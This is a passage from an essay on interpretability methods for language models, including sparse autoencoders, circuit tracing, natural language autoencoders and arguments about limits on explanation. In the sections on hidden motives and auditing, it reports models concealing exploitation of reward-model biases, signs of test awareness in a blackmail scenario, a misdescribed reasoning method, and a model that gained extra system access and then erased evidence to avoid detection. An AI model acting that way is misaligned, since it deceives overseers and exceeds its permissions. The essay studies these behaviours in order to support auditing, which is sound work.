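If concepts correspond to directions, researchers need a way to find those directions. The most popular tool has been the sparse autoencoder, a separate network that takes in all the activations from one point in a language model. It describes them as a mixture of a few directions from a large dictionary, then rebuilds the activations from that description. Training adjusts the autoencoder to make this loss as small as possible:

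loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ)

- x is the original list of activations and x̂ is the rebuilt one. The first term is the squared distance between them, so it penalises inaccurate rebuilding.
- f₁ to fₙ are the strengths of the n directions in the dictionary. None can be negative, and most should be zero. The autoencoder multiplies each direction by its strength and adds the results to get x̂.
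- λ is the price of using directions. If it is too low, the autoencoder uses too many at once, and if it is too high, it leaves out weak ones that matter.

Every direction has a length of 1. Otherwise the autoencoder could avoid the penalty by combining very long directions with tiny strengths.

In the example with five concepts, the point for "heart" is (0.31, 0.95). An autoencoder with all five directions in its dictionary can rebuild this point using "heart" at strength 1, with a penalty of λ. It could also use the directions on either side of "heart", each at strength 1.62, but the penalty would then be 3.24λ. The penalty therefore steers training towards the simpler description.

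In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) point out that nothing in this training rewards directions for making sense to people. Afterwards, a person or another language model has to label each direction by looking at the texts that activate it most strongly. The usual test of a label is how well it predicts the direction's activations on other texts. A label can pass this test and still be wrong if it describes something that often occurs alongside what the direction responds to.

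Researchers can test a feature's label more directly by changing the feature. In 2024 Anthropic found millions of features in Claude 3 Sonnet, including one that became active at mentions and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge. Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude* (2024) reports that when researchers turned this feature up, the model recommended spending $10 on driving across the bridge and paying the toll. It also wrote about a car that longed to cross the bridge on a foggy day when asked for a love story. This is good evidence that the feature influences what the model writes, but it covers only one of millions of features.

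A control experiment in 2025 cast doubt on the scores researchers use to evaluate whole dictionaries of features. Sparse autoencoders trained on transformers with random weights, which had learned nothing, did about as well on several common measures as those trained on real language models.

Text itself may be part of the reason. A random network produces similar activations for similar inputs, so an autoencoder can find a direction that responds to "bridge" even if the network does not use the concept. Some features of trained models clearly come from learning, but researchers cannot identify them from the average scores.

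*God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* describes how enthusiasm for these dictionaries faded in 2024 and 2025. Different teams extracted different features from the same model. A feature labeled "God" might respond to any vaguely religious or awe-inspiring text, and sometimes to seemingly unrelated text. On practical tasks such as lie detection, the dictionaries generally did no better than simpler methods.

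### From Dallas to Austin

Emmanuel Ameisen, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic introduced circuit tracing in 2025 to trace how a model gets from a question to an answer, which a list of features at one point in the model does not explain.

The researchers first trained a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder. A sparse autoencoder rebuilds the activations it takes in, whereas a transcoder imitates what the model's layers of neurons do to them. Both use only a few active features at a time. Replacing those layers with the transcoder gives a replacement model with more readable parts. The researchers then ran a prompt through this model and calculated how much each active feature contributed to later features and to the answer. They showed these contributions as arrows between features in a diagram called an attribution graph.

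In the best-known example, described by Šekrst and Geld, Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. In the attribution graph, a feature for Texas became active before the model produced "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas feature with one for California in the original model, it produced "Sacramento". If the model had gone straight from Dallas to Austin, as it could have because the two names often occur together in texts, this change should not have produced California's capital.

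Šekrst and Geld object that the graph describes the replacement model rather than the original, and that two mechanisms can produce the same outputs but work differently inside. They compare this to drawing conclusions about one organism from experiments on another. They acknowledge that the Sacramento test reduces the problem, because the original model gave the new answer. But the test does not remove the problem, because the features came from the transcoder.

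Circuit tracing can also show whether a model's description of its own methods is correct. When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for 36 + 59, one path through the model estimated that the sum was near 92, and another used the 6 and the 9 to determine that the last digit was 5. Together these gave 95. When Claude was asked how it got the answer, its reply instead described the method taught in schools, which is to add the ones, carry the 1 and add the tens.

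Claude had presumably learned to describe addition from people's explanations, and had learned to do addition separately, by predicting answers. A teacher would have accepted its description, but it was a poor account of how Claude had added the numbers.

Lindsey and colleagues estimated that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even for those prompts, they explained only a small fraction of what the model was doing. Each graph also takes a lot of human work, which Šekrst and Geld consider the main obstacle to using the method on a model that answers billions of questions.

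In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) traced circuits without a replacement model. They report that circuits made of a model's own neurons are as sparse as those made of sparse autoencoder features, so they calculated the neurons' contributions directly. This removes the doubt about whether the replacement model is faithful, but someone still has to work out what each neuron responds to.

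### Translating activations into English

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, replaced the dictionary of directions with ordinary English. They made two modified copies of a language model. The first, the verbaliser, takes in a list of activations from one layer and writes a few short paragraphs about it. The second, the reconstructor, reads only those paragraphs and tries to rebuild the activations. Training makes this loss as small as possible:

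loss = average of ‖h − R(z)‖²

Here h is the original list of activations, z is the text the verbaliser wrote about h, and R(z) is the list the reconstructor rebuilt from that text. The reconstructor learns by gradient descent, and the verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward the closer R(z) is to h.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues judged each autoencoder by comparing its loss with the loss from always guessing the average activations. If guessing the average gives a loss of 10 and the autoencoder has a loss of 3, the autoencoder has captured 70% of the variation. Their autoencoders for three Claude models captured between 60% and 80%.

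The loss does not require the verbaliser's text to be readable, so before the main training, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text and write down what a language model would probably be "thinking about" at the end of each. They trained the verbaliser to imitate these summaries and later penalised it for drifting too far from them. In early experiments without the summaries, some autoencoders produced garbled text even though the rebuilding improved.

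A verbaliser's fluent English could still contain a private code, for example in the order of its paragraphs. To check for this, the researchers reordered and paraphrased the explanations and translated them into French. Activations rebuilt from the altered text were only slightly less accurate, so most of the information was probably in the ordinary meaning of the words.

The explanations can reveal things that are absent from a model's output. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The explanations mentioned Russian long before the answer began, and in one case before the word "vodka", a possible clue, had appeared in the prompt. The researchers suspected that faulty training data had taught the model to guess users' "real" native language. They searched the data and found prompts translated into English but paired with answers still in the original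 language.

In another case, researchers rigged a calculation tool to return 492 when the right answer was 491. Claude reported 491 without mentioning the tool's result. The explanations suggested that Claude had worked out 491 before using the tool and then relied on that answer. An attribution graph supported this by showing that a feature for numbers ending in 91 outweighed one for numbers ending in 92.

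Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested explanations by editing them. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, ending in "grab it". The explanation of Claude's activations at the end of that line mentioned "rabbit" as a likely rhyme. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and "carrots" to "cheese" in the explanation, rebuilt activations from both versions, and added the difference to Claude's own activations. Claude then ended the next line with "mouse" or "house" only about half the time, and some of the lines were odd, such as one about "a mouse in a house of a cat".

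### Suspicions and hidden motives

Developers test models in invented situations to see whether they behave badly, but a model that recognises a test may behave better than usual. In one test, Claude learns that an engineer who plans to shut it down is having an affair, which gives it a chance to blackmail him. In one run, Claude did not blackmail the engineer and wrote nothing about a test, but an explanation of its activations included the phrase "a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

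According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the explanations indicated awareness of a test on 26% of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks. In a test of whether Claude would do something destructive, such as delete important files, the figure was 16%, although Claude never mentioned being tested. It was below 1% in real conversations with users.

These percentages don't measure how often Claude believes it is in a test. The researchers sampled 50 points in each response and counted the response if at least one explanation mentioned a test, so more samples would probably have given higher figures. But the figures moved as expected when the researchers made the prompts more realistic or changed activations associated with testing. Šekrst and Geld accept that something in the model tracks the difference between tests and real use, but they argue that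 it could be responding to how artificial a prompt looks rather than representing a belief about being tested.

The auditing experiment avoids some of this uncertainty because the researchers knew the right answer. They used a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that an earlier team had given a hidden motive. That team first trained it on documents about an invented Oxford study of 52 biases in reward models, the systems that score a language model's answers during training. They then trained it to exploit 47 of these biases and conceal this. For example, it put chocolate in recipes because it had learned that reward models gave such recipes higher scores.

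An AI agent then had to find the motive that connected these odd habits. Without access to the training data, it succeeded 12% to 15% of the time with a natural language autoencoder and less than 3% of the time without one, even when it had other interpretability tools. In a typical success, the agent prompted the model to add chocolate to a recipe and found an explanation that described this as a known bias of reward models.

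The autoencoder's training data contained none of the documents about the invented study, but the autoencoder began as a copy of the model with the hidden motive, so its weights already encoded their content. The results also depended on the layer, since autoencoders for a later layer mentioned some of the individual biases but not reward models. When the agent could search the documents from the model's early training, it often found the invented study almost immediately, and the autoencoder did not help.

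A success rate of 15%, though poor for a smoke alarm, is more useful in an investigation, because an investigator can try many times and a correct guess is often easier to check than to come up with.

### Fluent mistakes

Some explanations are false. One explanation of the rabbit couplet mentioned the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which was not in the prompt. Another, for a text about Korean history, named a chronicle that does not appear in the text.

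Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the explanations were more often right about the general theme of a text than about names, quotations and other details. Statements that recurred in the explanations of several neighbouring words were also more reliable. The researchers therefore look for repeated themes in the explanations and confirm important findings by other methods. The rate of false statements stayed about the same throughout training.

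Šekrst and Geld trace the problem to the loss, which rewards text for identifying the activations, whether or not it describes them correctly. An explanation might therefore help the reconstructor find the right activations and still be wrong about what they do, just as a library shelf number can locate a book without describing its plot.

*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) tested this on an autoencoder for Qwen2.5-7B, an open-weight model. Another language model made small changes to the verbaliser's explanations, such as replacing "trademark" with "copyright" in a description of a user's legal question. The reconstructor then rebuilt activations from both versions. If the explanations distinguished truth from falsehood well, the activation rebuilt from the true version should almost always have been closer to the original activation.

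| Rival to the true explanation | How often the true one came closer |
|---|---|
| Explanation of a different conversation | 100% |
| The same explanation with one false claim | 60% |
| The same explanation with one, two or four false claims | 56% to 64%, depending on the number |

Random guessing would give 50%. The reconstructor seemed to respond more to wording than to truth. One false claim increased its error by an average of 0.06 degrees, while a light paraphrase that kept every claim true increased it by 1.78 degrees.

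The result for one false claim came from only 35 conversations and could be due to chance. Denamganaï also assumed that the verbaliser's own explanations were true, which they sometimes aren't. The reconstructor stood in for a human reader, who could see at once from the conversation whether it was about trademarks. A reader who wants to know what a model is planning has no such text to check, and may have only an explanation that would sound just as convincing if it were false.

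One repair Denamganaï proposes is to reward explanations during training for distinguishing true accounts from similar false ones. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) rewarded truth more directly. For the last 50 steps of training, a language model checked claims against the source text where possible, rewarding true ones and penalising false ones. This made the explanations substantially more accurate. But doing it throughout training made them vague and full of hedges, presumably because a vague claim is harder to get wrong.

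Letting the verbaliser use activations from several layers and from earlier words improved most of its test results. Training it for longer was less reliable. Performance on some tests, such as naming the technique behind a mathematical answer, improved at first and then declined while the reconstruction score kept rising.

Bazzani and Mossing also found a reason to keep using the method. They asked Qwen3-8B to guess a blogger's age, a book's period or the native language of an essay's author. In almost every version of the test, the model did better when it read explanations of its own activations than when it read the text itself. The explanations must have contained information that the model had picked up from the text but could not easily report.

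### Are the neurons already clean?

These methods grew out of the belief that single neurons were too confusing to study. On 15 October 2026, Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, disputed this belief in the essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. Cammarata had helped make the cat-and-car neuron famous in 2020, and now argued that researchers had misunderstood it.

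On the new interpretation, the neuron detects V shapes, such as a cat's pointed face or the front of a car seen at an angle. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that the neuron also responds to pool tables, but not to a Dobermann's face or a snail's shell. According to HeadTopics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, Cammarata spotted the pattern in about five seconds, after thousands of hours studying the network. On 30 October, Cammarata revised the essay to clarify that the neuron does still detect cats and cars, which share the V shape.

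People can find something in common between almost any two things, so a label invented after looking at cats and cars is weak evidence by itself. The pool table and the snail's shell are stronger evidence because "V shape" also describes them, while "cats and cars" does not.

Cammarata attributes most of the remaining confusion to "recursive generalization", in which a neuron acquires related meanings as it learns. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the essay's example of a neuron that first detected "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Another neuron responded to "pr", to scrambled-looking web addresses and to some Bengali. Cammarata decoded the addresses and translated the Bengali, and found "pr" words in both. The things each neuron responds to are related in ways an observer wouldn't notice at first, whereas superposition would put unrelated things together.

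The essay's main figures come from a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open-weight language model. Cammarata estimates that about 90% of its "neuron poles" have one main job, often with small offshoots. About 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. A neuron in this kind of model can have a positive or a negative activation, and a pole is one of these two sides. News reports have set this figure beside two others, for the older model GPT-2 XL:

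| Model and year | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, 2023 | Neurons that the researchers managed to interpret | 1.7% of 307,200 |
| GPT-2 XL, 2026 | Neurons with one main meaning | About 70% of a random 500 |
| Qwen3-32B, 2026 | Neuron poles with one main job | About 90% |

The 1.7% of neurons explained in 2023 and the newer figures of 70% and 90% are based on different standards, so comparing them doesn't show how much more researchers understand now. In 2023 Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI had a language model write a label for each neuron, and counted a neuron towards the 1.7% only if another model could use the label to predict the neuron's activations fairly well. The newer figures include any neuron that seems to have one main meaning, which is an easier standard to meet. A neuron's main meaning could be "V shapes" even if nobody could use that label to predict how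 strongly the neuron responds to a given photograph.

The figure for Qwen3-32B comes from a much newer model. It also counts each neuron's positive and negative poles separately, so a neuron that responds to one thing when positive and an unrelated thing when negative would count as two successes. Better AI tools must account for some of the improvement, but how much cannot be determined from these figures. Scoring the new labels with the 2023 method would give a fairer comparison.

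Some people at OpenAI greeted the essay as a historic event. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind and was the lead researcher on the modular addition network, called it interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*. He thinks the essay defines a neuron with a single meaning too loosely, and several of its examples still look polysemantic to him. Reasonable people could disagree about the "do it yourself" neuron, for example, because it has one history, but predicting its activations requires knowing about both the spelling and the phrase.

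Nanda also worries about completeness, because someone may understand part of what a neuron does without being able to guarantee that it does nothing else. Hindustan Times gives the fanciful example of a neuron for pointed objects that, combined with one for socks, forms part of a plan to take over the world. A real case is the network for modular addition, where researchers knew which frequencies the neurons used but still disagreed about how the neurons combined the inputs.

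Cammarata replies to such worries that understanding compounds, as in a crossword, because each neuron researchers identify limits what its neighbours could be doing. This is plausible, but it would be easier to judge if the identified neurons helped researchers predict a model's behaviour on new prompts.

*Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (November 2026) comes closer to such a test. It looked for small groups of neurons in Llama-3.1-8B that work together, without choosing the behaviours in advance. On 10.3% of new prompts, groups of at most 128 neurons passed tests of necessity and sufficiency within at least one layer. This means, roughly, that the behaviour depended on those neurons and that they were enough to produce it without the others in that layer. The groups handled tasks such as grammatical agreement, copying and arithmetic.

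This supports the idea that neurons are useful units, as does Arora and colleagues' work on circuits. But no group passed for about nine prompts in ten. Some of those prompts may depend on larger groups, so researchers might be able to explain more than 10.3%.

Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and has promised a technical companion paper. Mowshowitz considers it an important update about how language models form, but not a sign that anyone is about to solve interpretability. *The Beauty of Something Grown* is hopeful about the essay but also says the field is still very far from solving it.

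### Settling for what is useful

Before the essay appeared, some of the field's leading researchers had moved away from the goal of a complete explanation. Nanda described his team's change of direction in a December 2025 talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*. The team now chooses problems that matter for the safety of current models and measures its progress on tasks with testable results. The auditing experiment is one such task, because the researchers knew which motive the agent was supposed to find.

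Researchers with a practical goal can use simple methods that explain very little. To build a basic linear probe, for example, they average a model's activations over many texts about cats, which gives a direction for "cat". They can then measure how far new activations lie along that direction. This takes little enough compute to run on a huge number of texts, but it does not explain how the model recognises cats or what it does with the concept.

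Natural language autoencoders fit the same approach, although they need much more computation. The verbaliser generates about 500 tokens for every activation it reads, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to explain every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens. Researchers instead use these autoencoders to investigate particular incidents. In one that Bazzani and Mossing mention, an early version of Claude Mythos Preview found a way to give itself extra access to a computer system and then removed the evidence. Explanations of its activations described the clean-up as an attempt to avoid detection.

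Anthropic has used the method in pre-release audits of its models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview. The method is still too expensive for large-scale monitoring of a model during training, but Anthropic is working to make it cheaper and more reliable.

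## Could some networks be impossible to explain, even in principle?

Researchers cannot explain most of what happens inside a large model. This may be temporary, as it was with modular addition, but some people in the field suspect that part of it is permanent. *The Beauty of Something Grown* quotes Chris Olah's remark that a large fraction of the neural network universe may be "effectively unobservable dark matter". Several arguments support this suspicion, but they rely on different meanings of "explainable in principle", which has at least four.

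### Four meanings of "in principle"

When Claude answered "Austin" to the question about Dallas, someone could have meant any of the following by calling the answer explainable:

| Meaning | What it would take | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Someone can record every step | A log of every multiplication that led to "Austin" | Secure |
| Someone can find causes by intervening | A change inside the model that turns "Austin" into "Sacramento" | Secure for single changes, disputed for whole mechanisms |
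| The computation has a description much shorter than the weights | A compact account of how the model answers such questions | Shown for some small networks, disputed for large models |
| A person can grasp that description | An account that someone could follow and use | Disputed for large models |

By one traditional definition, a record of a computation's steps is already an explanation. Lee, in *Do We Really Want Explainable AI?*, describes an explanation as a sequence of logical deductions from the starting data to the conclusion, and any computation supplies one. But Lee acknowledges that such a record would satisfy nobody. The same is true of Weinberg's tape of the molecules in a glass of water.

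Interventions are almost as reliable as records, but researchers cannot try every combination of changes. Even 300 neurons can be switched on or off in more combinations than there are atoms in the observable universe.

Even a short description might be too hard for people to understand. *Физик описал антиутопию будущего науки из-за ИИ* (72news.ru, 2026), a Russian summary of an excerpt from a book by the science journalist Grace Huckins, quotes the physicist Mario Krenn's prediction that computers will soon produce solutions in physics that physicists cannot understand. Krenn calls this a dystopia for science, but hopes that other tools, perhaps neural networks themselves, will break the solutions into manageable pieces.

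Krenn is worried about understanding the solutions, which is different from understanding the network that produced them. The same summary mentions that Anthropic's Fable 5.2 helped prove the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which concerns how far quantum computers can speed up calculations. Mathematicians can study that proof without knowing how the model found it.

The four grandmasters seem to have learned some of AlphaZero's ideas without having them explained in words. But Been Kim, who worked on that study, acknowledges that chess puzzles have no obvious counterpart in science. A scientist who could solve problems but not explain the method to colleagues would probably not be satisfied.

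### Searching for the smallest circuit

One argument for a limit is that finding a good explanation may take too much computation. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2024) analyses many versions of the search for circuits. In one version, the task is to determine whether a network contains a circuit, no larger than a given size, that gives the same output as the whole network on a single given input when everything else is removed.

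The obvious method for finding a circuit is to try every possible set of neurons. A network with 20 neurons has about a million sets, and one with 40 has about a trillion. Adolfi and colleagues proved that the problem is NP-complete. A proposed circuit is quick to check, in this case by running it once. But a fast method for finding one in every network would also solve thousands of other hard problems quickly, including many kinds of timetabling. Most computer scientists believe no such method exists.

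A circuit that works for one input may fail on the next, so researchers would usually prefer one that matches the network on every input. Finding such a circuit is even harder, because just checking a proposed one can be unmanageable. If the network takes 100 yes-or-no inputs, there are more than a million trillion trillion combinations to check. Many versions of the search remain hard even when an approximate answer is enough.

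These are worst-case results. They imply that any fast method will fail on some networks, but those could be strange networks that training never produces. Such proofs typically construct a network that encodes another hard problem. School timetabling is also hard in the worst case, but schools still manage it because the timetables they need are rarely the worst cases. Nobody has shown that trained language models are similarly easy, so the theorems are a good reason to distrust any method claimed to find the smallest circuit quickly in every model.

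Adolfi and colleagues found that some more modest goals are achievable, such as finding a "quasi-minimal" circuit, which gives the right output and contains at least one neuron it needs to do so. For a single input, if a searcher removes neurons from the full network one at a time in a fixed order, some removal must break it, because the full network gives the right output and an empty one doesn't. The searcher can find such a removal among a billion neurons in about 30 tests by repeatedly testing halfway between a version that works and one that fails. The circuit just before that removal is quasi-minimal, but it may still contain many neurons it doesn't need.

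This kind of hardness means that finding the smallest circuit could take impractically long. The circuit still exists, and an exhaustive search of a finite network would eventually find it.

### Forty-five thousand explanations

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) raised a different problem, that a search may find too many explanations. They studied a network small enough to search very thoroughly, with two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output. It had learned XOR, which is 1 if exactly one input is 1, and 0 otherwise.

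There are several ways to build XOR from simpler steps. One method checks whether at least one input is 1 and whether both are, and outputs 1 if only the first check is true. Another checks whether only the left input is 1 and whether only the right one is, and outputs 1 if either check is true. When both inputs are 1, both checks are true in the first method and false in the second, so one would expect the neurons' activations to reveal which method the network uses.

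The researchers first looked for circuits, parts of the network that could compute XOR on their own, and found 85. For each circuit, they listed the ways of interpreting its neurons' activations as the yes-or-no steps of a method for computing XOR. There were 535.8 consistent interpretations per circuit on average, or 45,543 in total. They then worked in the opposite direction, starting with two methods and searching for neurons that matched the steps so well that changing a step always had the same effect as changing the matching neurons. Both methods passed this test, and there were 159 ways to match them to neurons.

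A single neuron can have more than one interpretation. Suppose a neuron has two inputs, each either 0 or 1, and its activation is their sum. Someone who counts any activation above 0.5 as a yes will conclude that the neuron detects whether at least one input is 1, while someone who sets the cut-off at 1.5 will conclude that it detects whether both are.

Larger networks had more explanations. In networks trained on a single simple logical task, as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number rose from 38 to 910,000 when the researchers started with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when they started with methods. They also trained a bigger network to distinguish handwritten 0s from 1s, and found 3,209 working circuits in its last few layers alone. But networks trained on several tasks at once, up to four, had fewer explanations. Language models learn many tasks, so they may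 also have fewer competing explanations, but Méloux and colleagues reasonably reply that anyone who thinks the problem disappears in large models needs to show why.

Some of these explanations conflict less than you would expect from the totals. In the example above, "this neuron counts the 1s" covers both interpretations, which conflict only because the test was limited to yes-or-no steps. Also, a part of the network that can compute XOR by itself may not be the part that the whole network relies on, just as five people in an office may know the door code when only one of them opened the door this morning.

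Stricter tests could therefore eliminate many of the candidates. Méloux and colleagues suggest requiring an explanation to account for every state of the network and to justify leaving any part out. In their experiments, simplicity alone did not single out one explanation. Compact proofs are similarly strict because they assume the worst about whatever an explanation omits. They did distinguish between the rival accounts of the network that combines permutations.

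Another reply is that an explanation need not be unique. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) draw on the philosophy of science, where a mechanistic explanation describes how parts and their activities are organised so that they produce something. Mechanisms contain smaller mechanisms, so a biologist can treat the firing of a neuron as a single step or explain it by the opening and closing of channels in the cell's membrane. Neither account is the only true one. Williams and colleagues argue that neural networks may not have one correct division into parts either. When sparse autoencoders of different sizes split a model into coarser or finer features, both divisions may be valid, just as a country can be divided into both provinces and parishes.

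This only partly answers Méloux and colleagues, who fixed the behaviour and the type of explanation in advance so that the resulting explanations would be direct alternatives. But physicists accept a similar situation, in which the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics describe the world in different terms and make identical predictions. One could argue that explanations of a network likewise only need to predict its behaviour and help people control it. That standard is sensible for repairing a model, but less satisfactory if someone wants to know which of two methods the model actually used, for example because one of them involves lying.

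### The Donkey Kong transistor

Even if a system has a clear explanation, the usual methods may not find it. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied the tools of neuroscience to the MOS 6502, a chip used in the Apple I and the Commodore 64. Engineers understand this chip completely. It reads an instruction from memory, decodes it, and carries it out, for instance by adding two stored numbers. The part that adds is made of one-bit adders, which are made of logic gates, which are made of transistors.

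The researchers used a simulation of the chip's 3,510 transistors that could run three video games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. They had the complete wiring diagram and could record every transistor and wire, which produced about 1.5 gigabytes of data per second. In one experiment, they disabled transistors one at a time and checked whether each game would still start. Disabling any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect, while disabling any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Some of the others stopped only one game, so a naive researcher might have wrongly concluded that a transistor was specific to Donkey Kong.

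No transistor is specific to one game, because the transistors carry out simple operations that any game might need. An analysis of the wiring was also misleading, because it sorted the transistors into several types although the chip has only one. The methods found real patterns in the data but did not recover the sequence of reading, decoding and carrying out instructions, which most electrical engineering students learn.

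Researchers who study neural networks could make the same mistake. A neuron whose removal spoils a model's French might have nothing specifically to do with French. These researchers have much better access than neuroscientists, since they can record and change every activation, but Jonas and Kording had the same kind of access to their simulated chip, and it did not prevent the mistake.

The more important difference is the choice of experiments. Jonas and Kording tested the chip only with whole games, because neuroscientists cannot make an animal perform a single elementary operation. They note that lesions might have been more informative if the chip had repeatedly performed one mathematical operation. Researchers can do much the same with a language model by giving it 36 + 59 and then 36 + 58, or two sentences that differ by one word. They can also examine saved versions of the network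 from earlier in training, as Nanda and colleagues did.

The study also shows that a failure to explain something is weak evidence that no explanation exists. A neuroscientist who knew only these results might have decided that the chip was too complex for humans to understand, even though a textbook could have explained it. But the chip's designers built it in modules so that other people could work on it. Nobody designed a language model's weights that way, so they may not have such a neat hierarchy.

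### Is there anything short to say?

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, an article for AI Frontiers, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) doubt that advanced models have explanations short enough for a person to keep in mind. Such an explanation is perhaps a paragraph long, or less than a kilobyte, while the model's weights take up terabytes, so the explanation would have to compress them by more than a billion to one. If that were possible, they argue, developers could probably have built a far smaller model in the first place. They quote a similar argument from Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, that if there were simple rules for deciding whether a picture contains a pedestrian, someone would have solved the problem ages ago.

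A counting argument supports the idea that some networks have no short explanation. There are 2ⁿ different files of n bits, but fewer than 2ⁿ⁻¹⁰ descriptions that are more than ten bits shorter, so fewer than one file in 1,000 can be shortened by more than ten bits. Trained weights are not a typical file, though. The network that adds modulo 113 has over 200,000 weights, yet one formula with five frequencies captures most of what it does. For a larger model, a failed search for a short description could never prove that none exists, because no general method can find the shortest description of a file.

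A complete description of a language model would be long, if only because it would have to include every fact the model has learned. A telephone directory is also hard to compress, but one sentence can explain how to use it. A large model might similarly combine many facts with a smaller number of methods for using them. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi go further and hypothesize that neural networks contain implicit explanations that people can extract and understand, but Hendrycks and Hiscott consider it an unsupported assumption that networks contain reasoning steps small enough for people to follow.

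Hendrycks and Hiscott's more worrying argument is that a summary of a model keeps the general patterns and drops the rare cases, which are often the dangerous ones. An account of a self-driving car that was right about every ordinary street would not be very reassuring if it left out what the car does on a bridge with no grass.

A short description can also be useless, because a useful one has to save people from repeating the computation. If AlphaZero's training run was exactly repeatable, its chess network can be completely described by the rules of chess, the training program and the number that determined its random starting weights. Anyone with enough computers could rebuild the network from these and still not know why AlphaZero provoked that pawn before retreating its bishop.

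To add the whole numbers from 1 to 1,000, one can do 999 additions or use the formula 1,000 × 1,001 ÷ 2, which gives 500,500. Some processes may have no such shortcut. The physicist and software developer Stephen Wolfram calls a process computationally irreducible if the only way to learn its result is to carry out the steps. In *What's Really Going On in Machine Learning?*, Wolfram argues that machine learning is fundamentally connected to this phenomenon. On this view, training selects a computation that happens to fit the examples from an enormous supply of complicated ones, rather than constructing a tidy mechanism. According to the publisher's summary of Wolfram's later book, this is why some of machine learning's successes resist explanation and why the field may never have a simple unifying theory.

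Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of deep learning, also doubts, for fundamental reasons, that people will ever be able to interpret what happens inside neural networks, although they may find interesting clues. He said this in an October 2024 talk quoted by the Spanish technology site Xataka. The remark is an expert's opinion rather than an argument. He also hoped that the process by which an AI reaches its answers could be divided into interpretable parts. Developers might achieve this by designing systems differently, even if the networks inside them stayed opaque.

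Other sciences deal with irreducible detail by describing systems at a higher level. Nobody can follow every molecule in a bicycle pump, but if the volume of air halves and its temperature stays the same, the pressure roughly doubles. Doctors can explain how a heart pumps blood without mentioning atoms. Hendrycks and Hiscott make this point themselves, citing meteorology and psychology. They recommend studying patterns of activity across many neurons, which researchers can identify and strengthen or suppress, for example to make a model more honest. So they object to explanations that start with single neurons and small circuits, not to all attempts to explain models.

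Williams and colleagues reply that mechanistic interpretability isn't committed to the lowest level, because a mechanism can have large parts as well as small ones. They therefore disagree with Hendrycks and Hiscott less than the title of Hendrycks and Hiscott's article suggests. They still disagree mostly about where to start and how much money to spend. Cammarata's more recent findings about single neurons offer at least some encouragement to people who start at the lowest level.

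The comparison with gases is too optimistic in one respect. Gas laws work because molecules are nearly interchangeable and their differences average out, but in a model a small group of weights may matter a great deal for a particular question. An organism is a better comparison. Biologists have no equation for a mouse, but they have thousands of partial explanations that fit together, and they keep finding exceptions. If large models are like this, people may come to understand most of what the models do without ever being able to guarantee that they have missed nothing.

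In *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, Nguyen (2026) takes seriously the possibility that neural networks have no short description that people could understand. In that case, researchers might need standards for scientific knowledge that demand less interpretability. Nguyen distinguishes these standards from "operational rigor", the testing and monitoring that make a system dependable in use. AI developers use testing as a substitute for a theory that predicts how their systems behave, whereas aircraft engineers already have such a theory when they test their machines.

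### Would a limit point to another source?

Even if any of these limits is real, it would not suggest that a model draws on knowledge from outside its training and computation, because the arguments for them start from the opposite assumption. Adolfi and colleagues proved their theorems about networks as mathematical objects, and every step of an irreducible process follows the rule that defines the process. Nguyen points out that mathematics and code specify a neural network entirely. A physicist's equations, by contrast, may be wrong about the physical object they describe. The main limit on predicting a network is the difficulty of understanding it.

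Engineers can test whether anything besides the weights, the input and the random numbers used to choose words contributes to an answer. If something did, a second computer given the same weights, input and random numbers should sometimes give a different answer, even after engineers had ruled out differences in software, rounding and timing. Companies run copies of the same model on thousands of machines, and when the copies disagree, engineers look for differences of this kind.

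A limit on explanation could make it impossible to say how a model reached a particular answer, and that would be a real loss. But the answer would still have come from the model's computation, even if nobody could follow it. Similarly, no person could work out the trillionth digit of π by hand, yet nobody thinks the digit came from anything other than calculation.

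## Is there any good reason to defer to a model that nobody fully understands?

Deferring to a source means accepting its answer without having followed how it reached that answer, and everyone does this regularly. There are good reasons to defer to an AI model, but its opacity isn't one of them.

### From opacity to authority

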